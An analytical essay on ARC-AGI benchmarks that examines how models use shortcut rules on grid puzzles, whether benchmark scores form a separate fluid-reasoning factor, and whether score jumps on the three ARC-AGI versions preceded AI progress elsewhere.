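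However, shortcuts did lower the scores. o3's grid was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule for a text puzzle, but only 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Extra test inputs therefore catch many shortcuts, but nearly all the published puzzles in the original ARC set have just one test input to catch them.

The study has some limits. A stated rule may not be how the model reached its answer, although rule and grid agreed in more than 90% of cases. Judging the rules also took some interpretation, and pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on a sample of 192 rules. When the team ran 48 test inputs three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall rates hardly changed between runs, so they describe a model's tendencies better than its approach to any one puzzle.

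It is also debatable whether an unintended rule counts against fluid reasoning. Cattell defined fluid ability in terms of perceiving relations, and a model that notices from three examples that the colour to keep is always the second rarest has perceived a relation that few people would look for. The model lacks the human preference for rules about whole objects. People's explanations mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' did, and cells, rows and values much less often. Chollet built humanlike concepts into the benchmark through Core Knowledge, and the results are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models reason with those concepts than against the claim that they can work out something new.

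### More test inputs, and a look inside

Moskvichev and colleagues wrote their puzzles by hand because they doubted that a program could produce interesting variations on a concept without understanding it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) later built a generator that makes puzzles by combining a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. For example, it might take a layout with a yellow frame, select the objects inside the frame and recolour them green. They used it to make 1,600 new puzzles, with ten test inputs each, and checked them all by hand.

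The best of the eight open reasoning models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. For 70% of the puzzles, then, its approach worked on some inputs but not others. If the model had understood each puzzle either completely or not at all, all three figures would be the same.

That could come from a partial rule or a shortcut, but it could also come from carelessness. A solver who knows the rule and draws each grid correctly 90% of the time would get all ten right only 35% of the time. Without results from people on the same ten inputs, it is hard to say how bad 23% is. Most of the puzzles were evidently fair, since for 69% of them at least one model solved all ten inputs, taken one at a time.

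Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the numbers that represent a puzzle inside Qwen's network just after it had processed the third demonstration. They compared each puzzle's representation with those of two others, one that used the same action, such as recolouring or moving, and one that used a different action. In the middle of the network, the representation of the puzzle with the same action was closer 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Matching the puzzles closely for visual features lowered this only to 72%. Puzzles with the same concept, such as "inside and outside", were closer 65% of the time.

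So Qwen had formed some abstractions, but they were more about what to do than about the spatial ideas behind the puzzles. This isn't much evidence of general reasoning, because a small network that the researchers trained only on these puzzles grouped them by action even more clearly, at 86%, and solved just 18% of the test inputs. The researchers caution that they have not shown Qwen uses these groupings when it answers.

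Proofs allow a stricter check than puzzles because every step is written out. Arkoudas and Batzoglou, who built the ProofGrid tests of abstract logic, compared the steps models wrote in their proofs with the same models' judgments of single steps. Models often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown those steps alone. This looks more like an ability that models apply unreliably than one they lack, and grading only final answers would often miss it.

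### Reading the grid and drawing the answer

Models may fail grid puzzles because they have trouble reading the grid, as anokas found by enlarging a puzzle for o1-mini. Similarly, a person with poor eyesight might fail Raven's matrices without being a poor reasoner.

In the ConceptARC study, models scored much higher when they were given the tasks as text rather than images. Without tools, o3 got 77% of the grids right from text and 6% from images, Gemini got 66% and 4%, and Claude got 60% and 5%. People, who worked from images, got 73% right on their first attempt.

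Most of the models' failures on images seem to have been visual errors rather than failures to reason. With Python available, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the image puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29%. Gemini stated it for 24% and drew the right grid for 6%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put an object slightly out of place or matched a colour to the wrong digit. The team found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. More reasoning hardly helped o3 with images, but Python did, probably because the model could use image-processing software to read the grid.

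Drawing the answer can be as hard as perceiving the puzzle. On text puzzles about counting, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 got 80% right and people got 61%. On puzzles about cleaning up a pattern, where the solver has to reproduce almost the whole grid without the stray cells, o3 got 47% and people got 89%. When Mondorf and colleagues used puzzles whose answers showed the counts as stripes across the original grid, counting was one of the hardest concepts for the models they tested. A low score on one concept may therefore not mean that the solver failed to understand it.

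Presenting the tasks as text also distorts the scores. In a small additional experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, such as "&" for 2 and "@" for 3, and gave the public evaluation tasks to GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The rules were the same, and the choice of symbols should not matter to a solver who reasons about shapes and positions.

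Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted the model to the usual digits. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that Gemini 3 used the colour code without being told it. But punctuation marks might also be harder for a model to process in a grid than digits, regardless of its training. Shuffling the digits among themselves would separate the two explanations better, because the grids would still contain only digits. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept about four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score without the usual digits, so they can't account for most of it.

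Scores on text versions of the puzzles can overstate a model's ability to abstract, because the model can exploit extra patterns in the digits. When the puzzles are given as images, the score can be too low because the model can't see them properly. The evidence on images comes from 2025 models, and newer ones may see better.

### Do the scores form a factor of their own?

Much of the evidence that fluid reasoning is a distinct ability in people comes from how their test scores correlate. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between two tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that could produce this pattern.

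Suppose a thousand people take two matrix tests and two vocabulary tests. If the two tests of each kind correlate at 0.7, but a matrix test and a vocabulary test correlate at only 0.3, describing the results takes two factors, one that looks like fluid reasoning and one that looks like crystallized knowledge. If every pair correlates at 0.7, a single factor is enough. In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. The leading model of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, adds about 16 narrower abilities, including fluid reasoning.

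Ilić and Gignac looked for the same structure in language models. They took public results from March 2024, removed near-duplicate models, and analysed 591 models on 12 tests. Correlations between tests averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation, more than in people. They had also expected four narrower factors, including fluid reasoning, but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

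This is weak evidence against a separate fluid ability, because the tests used to measure that ability did not require much fluid reasoning. Two consisted of school mathematics problems. In the third, HellaSwag, the task is to pick the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog that keeps running away. HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematics tests, which were supposed to measure the same ability as HellaSwag. None of the 12 tests resembled an ARC puzzle.

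An earlier analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), did find a reasoning factor. It covered 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks, including two artificial pattern-matching tasks meant to test fluid reasoning. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, explained 82% of the variation. The reasoning factor included the pattern-matching tasks, but also mathematics and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that the researchers had labelled as a test of knowledge.

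Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor with 29 models and 27 tasks, although a second method gave similar factors. The reasoning factor may also largely describe whatever set two versions of one OpenAI model apart from the other models. In the table of factor scores, those two versions scored 3.6 and 3.1 on reasoning, the next model scored 1.0, and most of the others scored below zero.

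Later analyses mostly find that one dimension dominates benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also found a large general component across benchmarks in 2025. Its second component mainly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at tasks involving tools and relatively weak at mathematics and vision. This difference between companies' products has no obvious counterpart in human psychology.

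*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations between tests, but the correlation between a programming test and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge, was just 0.04. In a separate analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the second component separated MATH and GPQA, which contain difficult mathematics and science questions, from easier arithmetic and programming. The paper calls this a contrast between reasoning and execution, but it doesn't separate fluid reasoning from knowledge, since GPQA requires a lot of knowledge.

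Patel and colleagues estimated each model's ability separately for different categories of problem in the GIM benchmark and found that it was usually close to the model's overall ability. They attribute this to the benchmark's design, because a typical GIM problem requires several kinds of reasoning at once. We therefore can't tell from this result whether models' fluid reasoning scores would diverge from their other scores on tests that isolate fluid reasoning.

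A model's score on an ARC test doesn't always match its scores on other tests, or even on other versions of ARC. DeepSeek's R1 was much better at competition mathematics than at ARC-AGI-1, and Inkling 2 Small was much better at ARC-AGI-2 than at ARC-AGI-3. Finding out whether such gaps reflect a fluid factor would require testing many models on several kinds of unfamiliar task and several tests of knowledge. If fluid reasoning is a distinct ability in models, scores on grid puzzles, invented games and abstract proofs should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on law or biology.

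### What a factor means when the test takers are models

Even a clear result from such a study would be hard to interpret, because a factor describes how test takers differ from each other, not what goes on inside any one of them.

If a company trains three models on small, medium and large budgets, and uses the bigger budgets to buy more law textbooks and more practice puzzles, the models will rank in the same order on a law test and a puzzle test. Their scores will correlate strongly even if nothing they learned from law helped them with puzzles, and the general factor would reflect how much the company spent on each model.

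Suppose a rival company leaves out the textbooks and trains its models on a million extra generated puzzles. The models will be poor at law and excellent at puzzles, so puzzle scores will start to form a separate factor. That factor would come from practice, which is close to the opposite of fluid reasoning, though someone might confuse the two. Small specialised solvers such as CHARM are real examples.

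Real data show signs of such effects for two choices that developers make, model size and instruction tuning. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with model size. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, was associated with higher scores on the reasoning factor and lower scores on language modelling.

Models are also less independent of each other than people are, because many public ones are modified versions of the same few base models. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591, partly by discarding those with similar names, which is a rough way to identify related ones. Models also change quickly. The study's data predate reasoning models, which improved much more in some fields than in others, so factors from 2024 may not describe models in 2026.

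Psychologists also use evidence other than factor analysis. Age and brain damage affect fluid and crystallized ability differently, and cognitive tests predict results at school and at work. Models don't age as people do, but researchers can run experiments on them that would be impossible with people. For example, they could train two copies of a model identically, except that one gets extra puzzles and the other extra textbooks, and see which scores change together. This would be better evidence of what a benchmark measures than more correlations between scores.

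### Borrowing tests that were made for people

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten abilities, worth 10% each, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities. One is on-the-spot reasoning, their counterpart of fluid reasoning, which covers deduction, induction, planning, understanding other people's minds and adapting to feedback. By their scoring, GPT-4 earned none of the ten points for this ability and 27% overall, while GPT-5 earned seven points and 57% overall.

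Scoring on-the-spot reasoning separately from knowledge keeps a model's strength in one from hiding its weakness in the other. The equal weights in the total, however, are a convention. They make on-the-spot reasoning count exactly as much as speed, for instance. The human data don't establish how many points a machine should lose for lacking either, so the separate scores are more informative than the total.

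A more basic objection is that psychologists validated these tests on people, not machines. A matrix test takes less than an hour and samples only a little behaviour. It still gives some indication of how a person will cope with a new job, because people who are good at one of the abilities involved tend to be good at the others. Nobody has established the same correlation in machines, and the specialised solvers are clear exceptions to it. On this view, a model's score on Raven's matrices or ARC-AGI shows only how well it does on that test, and calling the score a measure of fluid intelligence assumes a correlation that a study would have to establish.

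Ilić and Gignac are cautious for a related reason. They call their general factor "artificial general ability" because it remains unclear whether language models show intelligence or only achievement, similar to what a person gains by studying hard. They are also cautious because their tests were narrow and included no spatial problems.

One can reply that any solver, human or machine, shows fluid reasoning by definition if a puzzle really is new to it and it works out the rule from three examples and applies it correctly. On this view, no correlation with other tests is needed to establish that the solver has reasoned fluidly. Similarly, a chess program that beats the world champion plays chess well, even if it can do none of the other things that chess champions usually can.

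The reply is sound only if the puzzle is new and the solver has found the rule, and contamination, practice on generated puzzles and shortcuts put those conditions in doubt. Even then, it supports only a modest conclusion. The chess program was good only at chess, though many people had expected a machine that could beat a champion to be intelligent in other ways too. Evidence from people doesn't carry over to models, so only evidence from models can show whether a high ARC-AGI score predicts success on other unfamiliar problems.

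## Did gains on these benchmarks come before gains elsewhere?

ARC-AGI scores are an early sign of progress only if they rise before other measures do. The leading models have made one large jump on each of the benchmark's three versions, and the dates of these jumps can be compared with the dates of gains elsewhere.

| Version | Scores before and after the jump | What had already improved | What improved afterwards |
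|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 18% in September 2024, then 75.7% to 87.5% in December 2024 | Chatbots in general, then competition mathematics and programming | Coding agents |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 8.6% at best in May 2025, 84.6% in February 2026, 95.0% in September 2026 | Coding agents and the length of software task a model can finish | Both of these, without a clear change of pace |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% in March 2026, then 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness | Coding agents, long software tasks and research mathematics | Too early to tell |

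The 95.0% is OpenAI's own figure, while ARC Prize published or verified the others.

In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize argues that gains on its ARC-AGI benchmark came before gains elsewhere. It says the "capstone achievement" of the first two versions was signalling the arrival of reasoning models and coding agents between late 2024 and late 2025. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program in which a model edits files, runs the code and fixes what went wrong. ARC Prize argues that reasoning at test time made models better at the puzzles and also made coding agents good enough to sell. ARC-AGI can be a good indicator of this progress without causing it.

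### The first jump and what followed it

The dates of the first jump fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025, and over 80% in May 2026. So coding agents had hardly begun to change how even an AI company worked when ARC Prize announced o3-preview's score in December 2024. Anyone who took the score as a sign that models would soon be much better at programming was right and had months to prepare.

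However, ARC Prize made the connection to coding agents in 2026, after the agents had succeeded. In early 2025 it had described o3-preview as a system that could adapt to unfamiliar problems in general, which could have led to many things besides better programming. o1's CodeForces results had already given a more direct sign of progress in programming in September 2024.

A bigger problem with treating ARC-AGI-1 as an early sign of useful AI is that scores barely rose between 2020 and 2024, while base models went from a curiosity to a product that people used for writing, translating and programming. Sherwood News puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $6 billion in 2024, the year in which GPT-4o scored 5%. OpenAI released its first reasoning model only that September, so most of this business must have been built on models that were bad at the puzzles.

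ARC Prize can reply that ARC-AGI-1 was never meant to detect that kind of progress, and that even the newest base models still did poorly on it in March 2026. This reply is consistent, but it narrows the claim considerably, because much economically important progress can then happen without changing the score.

### Had progress already sped up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a broader comparison by combining scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. April 2024 was five months before o1-preview came out and eight months before the o3-preview result.

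This comparison is partly circular because the 59 benchmarks that Epoch AI lists for the index include ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though not ARC-AGI-3. Few models have scores on all 59, and Epoch requires only four per model, so the two ARC benchmarks could supply half the scores for some models. The index also includes SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the time horizons discussed below, so it isn't independent of those either.

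The overlap probably doesn't explain the April date, though. ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped in December 2024, so including them should move the estimated date of the acceleration towards December. If Epoch left them out, the date would probably stay the same or move earlier, and an earlier date would weaken the claim that gains on these benchmarks came first.

The date is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that the method assumes a single break in the trend, while real accelerations might be more continuous. If progress had sped up gradually over a year and a half, the method would still give a single month as the date. The essay *General capability* raises a deeper problem, that modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on the index. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't really the same gain as going from 85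 to 100. The "90% faster" figure therefore depends partly on how the index is scaled.

More importantly, nobody could have seen the acceleration when it began in April 2024. Growth of 15 points a year after the break implies about 8 before it. The best score would have been only about 3 points above the old trend by September and about 5 by December, a gap easily mistaken for the effect of one good model. Epoch found the break in retrospect, using data up to December 2025. The o3-preview result was obvious the day ARC Prize announced it. Progress on the index probably sped up first, but ARC-AGI-1 gave a usable signal much sooner, and mathematics and programming gave one sooner still, in September 2024.

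METR, a research organization that tests AI systems on long tasks, provides another comparison by timing people with the relevant skills on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds on half the tasks. A model with a one-hour horizon would succeed on about half the tasks that take a person an hour, even if it needs only five minutes for each.

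In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the longest horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. This also suggests that progress sped up around 2024. But METR started the fit at the beginning of 2024 for convenience, so the result can't show whether the change came in January or December.

### ARC-AGI-2 rose with the other measures

ARC-AGI-2 has the best record of scores over time, because models passed through the middle of the scale instead of leaping over it:

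| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Best system in the technical paper | 3.0% | – |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% | – |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | – |
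| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's own figure | 95.0% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | – |

Several of these scores come from the survey by Vahdati and colleagues. They don't include the yearly competition, which limits how much computation entrants can use. Chollet and colleagues report that the competition closed on 3 November 2025 with a top score of 24%. The large commercial models had therefore only just overtaken the small specialised ones, if at all, when the steep part of the rise began.

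ARC Prize says the first two versions signalled coding agents by late 2025, but ARC-AGI-2 can't have contributed much to that signal before the autumn. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released their coding agents by the end of May 2025, when the best score ARC Prize had published on ARC-AGI-2 was 8.6%, for Claude Opus 4. *ARC-AGI-3* says that progress on ARC-AGI-2 "corroborated" the models' reasoning ability, which is a fair description but doesn't mean that ARC-AGI-2 gave advance notice of that ability.

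Time horizons also rose before ARC-AGI-2 scores did. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, a month before ARC-AGI-2 came out. GPT-5 reached 3.6 hours that August. After that, the two measures rose together. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, had a horizon of about 12 hours and scored 68.8%. METR has since corrected an error that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%, but this doesn't change the order of events.

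A time horizon can grow from minutes to hours while scores on any difficult test stay close to zero, so this comparison may be unfair to ARC-AGI-2. Scores that low can't show that models are improving, which is why its results gave no early sign of progress during that time.

There is a better example of a lead within the benchmark. The results of a costly harness in December 2025 were a good guide to what a model could do by itself in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% without an outside harness. The harness, Poetiq's, has a model keep revising its answers, and The Decoder attributes the saturation of the benchmark's first two versions largely to harnesses of this kind. ARC Prize calls such methods refinement loops and predicted in December that they would push AI reasoning further in 2026. It didn't say how much further or on which tasks, so the prediction was too vague to be a real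 test.

High scores on these benchmarks were also expensive before they became cheap. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a verified score of 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04 per task, less than a hundredth of what Poetiq's 54% had cost about eight months earlier. The same model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 per task, whereas in December 2024 o3-preview needed about $26 per task to score 75.7%, by ARC Prize's latest estimate. Even a very expensive high score is therefore useful to someone predicting when an ability will be cheap enough to use widely. But part of the price drop may come from training on similar puzzles, which would not make other work cheaper.

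### ARC-AGI-3 came after gains elsewhere

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours but scored 0.50% on the benchmark's games. ddxgz notes in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* that the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had improved on many other benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3 they scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In May, Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3 would have concluded that AI agents were not improving.

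Gains in mathematics also came before gains on ARC-AGI-3. By the time OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the benchmark, the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks of points and lines. Commercial success also came before high scores. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, when the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2%. That revenue covers everything Anthropic sells, but its agents were probably of substantial use to at least some customers.

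The harness may have caused some of this delay. Other models might have scored higher in March with the memory settings that OpenAI later used for Sol. A harness can delay when people outside the companies see signs of progress.

ARC Prize's best defence is that the two kinds of test measure different things. METR's tasks come with instructions and involve programming languages and tools that appear throughout the training data, whereas the player of an ARC-AGI-3 game isn't told the goal. A model could complete a day's programming and still fail at an unfamiliar game. On this view, the low scores in March correctly showed that models still had trouble with unfamiliar situations.

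I think this defence is reasonable as an account of what ARC-AGI-3 measures, but it replaces the claim that the benchmark gave early warning of agents in general with the narrower claim that it gives early warning of agents that can cope in unfamiliar settings. To test the narrower claim, someone would have to specify which settings, then check whether models got better in them after September 2026.

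*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, tries to track fluid reasoning and agentic ability separately by replacing Epoch's single score with four. It labels one axis "fluid intelligence" because the benchmarks that define it are ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT, another test of abstract puzzles. Long practical tasks, such as paid remote work and software engineering, define the agentic axis. The paper also places several groups of people on each axis, from average humans to committees of experts.

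At the end of August 2026, the best models were at about the level of a "skilled generalist" on both axes. The analysis projects that they will pass a committee of experts on the agentic axis by mid-2027, but won't pass the top human performers on the fluid axis until mid-2028. If anything, models are likely to get through the human range sooner on practical work than on puzzles. This order doesn't settle which axis leads, because it depends on how good people are at each kind of task. For the fluid axis to lead, its pace of progress would have to change before the pace on the agentic axis does.

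The data are too sparse to show whether gains on these benchmarks came before gains elsewhere. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, an average of about six per test taker. To get a stable answer, the analysis had to assume that each new model in a family is probably better than the last, which tends to smooth out the changes of pace one would look for. Even with that assumption, four of its ten runs reached a different answer, in which the best models were still below the average human on the fluid axis.

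### From launch to saturation

Each version of ARC-AGI has neared saturation in less time than the one before. ARC Prize offered its grand prize for a score of 85%, which is a convenient threshold for near saturation. The launch dates of the two later versions are in ARC Prize's list of posts.

| Version | Launch | First score at or near 85% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 87.5%, December 2024 | 61 months |
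| ARC-AGI-2 | 24 March 2025 | 84.6%, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 March 2026 | 99.9%, 3 September 2026 | 5 months |

The figures 61, 11 and 5 are not a reliable measure of how fast AI is accelerating, because the first and last are both doubtful. OpenAI never released o3-preview, and its 87.5% run cost thousands of dollars per task. Vahdati and colleagues list GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for about $12 per task, but this more practical saturation came only in December 2025. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra passed the mark only with the Provider Adapter harness.

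The choice of start date matters even more. For most of its first four years, ARC-AGI-1 had little money behind it and there were no reasoning models to try on it. ARC Prize launched its first big competition in June 2024, and a model passed 85% six months later. ARC-AGI-3 had a public preview in July 2025, so developers had seen this kind of game about 14 months before Astra's result. If we count from the first big competition for ARC-AGI-1 and from the preview for ARC-AGI-3, the three times are 6, 11 and 14 months, so they get longer instead of shorter. These start dates aren't clearly better than the launch dates, but a trend that reverses under another sensible choice of start date is weak evidence.

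There are still reasons to expect models to solve newer versions quickly. ARC Prize releases each version when the leading models are strong, and sets the difficulty just beyond what they can do. AI companies now watch these scores closely and report them when they launch a model.

The design of the games may make scores jump suddenly. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern, in which a model that figures out how a game works plays it about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, it had expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could win. Suppose winning a game takes five separate insights, and a model has the same chance of getting each. If that chance is 30%, the model wins 0.2% of its games. At 90% it wins 59%, and at 99% it wins 95%. Steady improvement in the underlying ability would therefore leave scores near zero for a long time and then raise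 them quickly.

The date of a jump in scores depends partly on how hard the designers made the benchmark. If the games in ARC-AGI-3 had been a little easier, scores might have risen in the spring of 2026, and the benchmark would have seemed to give an earlier sign of the same progress. Fast saturation also leaves little time to use the benchmark. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 2% until the summer of 2026 and close to 100% by early September. An analyst can't compare a few months of scores with revenue or employment figures that come out quarterly or yearly and often lag behind events.

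### How much three jumps can establish

Even if all three jumps had come before important gains elsewhere, three successes would be too few to rule out an indicator that is wrong more often than right. If a benchmark that gives no information had a 50% chance of success each time, it would have a one in eight chance of the same record. A benchmark that fails 63% of the time would still get three out of three about 5% of the time.

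AI was improving throughout this period, so a coin toss is also the wrong comparison. With time horizons doubling every 89 days, a roughly fourfold increase would follow any date within six months. A jump on a benchmark would count as an early sign only if growth was faster after it than before. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizons clearly show this after December 2024. In each, the pace changed earlier or at an uncertain date.

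The three cases are also not independent. Chollet created the first version of ARC in 2019 and worked on the other two with ARC Prize, which built each in response to progress on the previous version. The same few companies also produced all the jumps. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began to train on ARC-like puzzles in 2025, for example, this could have affected both the second and third jumps.

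The first of the three jumps came before coding agents spread, but after the gains in mathematics and programming that OpenAI reported for o1. The second happened alongside other progress, and the third came after large gains in software and mathematics. On a strict reading, that is one partial success out of three, in a case chosen after the fact.

### Since September 2026

Gains elsewhere could still follow the third jump. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra a "noticeable step-function change" in what the best models can do. Live Science reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks people may look back on this model's arrival as the moment AGI was created. If they are right, there should be signs of unusually fast progress in other fields over the following year or so.

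Epoch's index is a better test here than it was for the first jump, because it doesn't include ARC-AGI-3. The best score on the index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024. Over the last few months of that period, the leading models went from scoring nearly zero on ARC-AGI-3 to beating most people. Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore hardly visible in an average over many other tests. This is evidence against a simultaneous jump on all benchmarks, but not against ARC-AGI-3 gains coming first, since the gains elsewhere would then appear later.

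The models that followed have also been strong. Artificial Analysis gives Google's new model 53 points on its broad index of AI ability, the same as Astra (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). That is 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 on the same index by mid-November. This 12-point gain over Astra in ten weeks is a single reading. Judging whether it is unusually large would require comparing it with how fast the best score was rising before September, on an unchanged version of the index.

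Argon and Astra also show that models with nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 can have different strengths. Their scores there are within three points of each other, but they differ more on other tests, according to Google's own figures, reported in ASCII.jp's *Gemini、ついに覚醒か グーグル「Gemini 4 Argon」AstraやOpus 5.5超えるベンチマークも*. Argon scored 55.0% to Astra's 65.5% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, but led by 68.9% to 63.1% on the Vals Index, which covers professional office work. The commentator thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls the model a substantial advance for Google but isn't tempted to use it over the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

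PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. Gains on ARC-AGI-3 may have been an early sign of either result. But GPT-6 Cyber is a specialised security model and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controls robots, and nobody has shown that either relies on the ability to work out an unfamiliar game. Without results from earlier models on the same tasks, it is also unclear whether these gains were sudden or part of a steady trend.

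The public record may also be incomplete. According to Live Science, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. If companies hold back their strongest models, gains that followed the jump might not become public for a while.

A fair test would use existing measures other than ARC-AGI-3. If, by September 2027, the best score on Epoch's index has climbed well above its pace of about 15 points a year, the third jump will look more like an early sign of gains elsewhere. The evidence would be stronger if models improved most at unfamiliar work, which ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test.

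## What are the arguments for and against using them as early indicators?

Three jumps in six years are too few to show how often a rise on ARC-AGI is followed by gains elsewhere, so anyone deciding whether to watch these scores has to rely mostly on arguments about how such a test should work.

### Why a clean test might move first

Turning a new ability into a product takes time. A company that wants to sell an agent for insurance claims has to connect it to the insurer's records, teach it the forms, and reduce its error rate to a level customers accept. ARC Prize needs only access to the model to test it. If a new model is much better at handling unfamiliar situations, a puzzle score could show this within days, while an insurer might notice a year later. Fast Company's feature on the launch of ARC-AGI-3, *This new benchmark could expose AI’s biggest weakness* (2026), argues that agents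 will have to reason through unfamiliar situations to do most economically valuable work.

But companies may not develop abilities in that order. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that investment will decide which fields models automate next, starting with those where companies can profitably gather the data, computing power and labour. If so, an agent may learn to process insurance claims by practising on thousands of them long before any model can work out an unfamiliar game. Something like this happened with coding agents, which were already selling well when the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The argument for a clean test is stronger when a new ability comes from a general change of method, as it did with reasoning models, because companies then don't have to build the ability separately for each field.

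Secret tasks should also reduce false alarms. A company can raise its model's score on a public exam by training on the answers, even by accident. It could raise the score on secret puzzles only by at least making the model better at that kind of puzzle. That skill can still be narrow, as it is in the small networks trained only on grids.

A new ability can show up more clearly on a test where models score low than on one where they already score near the maximum. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. Chollet also sees low scores as useful in themselves. He told Fast Company that when a child can do something that stumps the most advanced systems, it is "a big red flashing light" that something important is missing.

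The drawback is that a score near zero hides any progress that falls short of success, and it can also discourage people from running the test. According to the same feature, models' low scores on ARC-AGI-1 in the early years limited the benchmark's adoption.

### What Chollet predicted and what ARC Prize said afterwards

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's summary of the interview. Semafor added that the test could be a useful early warning. Scores improved rapidly within six months of the release.

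In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet says that solving the games "the right way", without brute force or training on millions of games, takes the ingredients of human intelligence on a very small scale. He would not call even a system that did this human-level, because a player learns one of these games in five or ten minutes, while a person keeps learning for decades about a world with far more complicated causes and effects.

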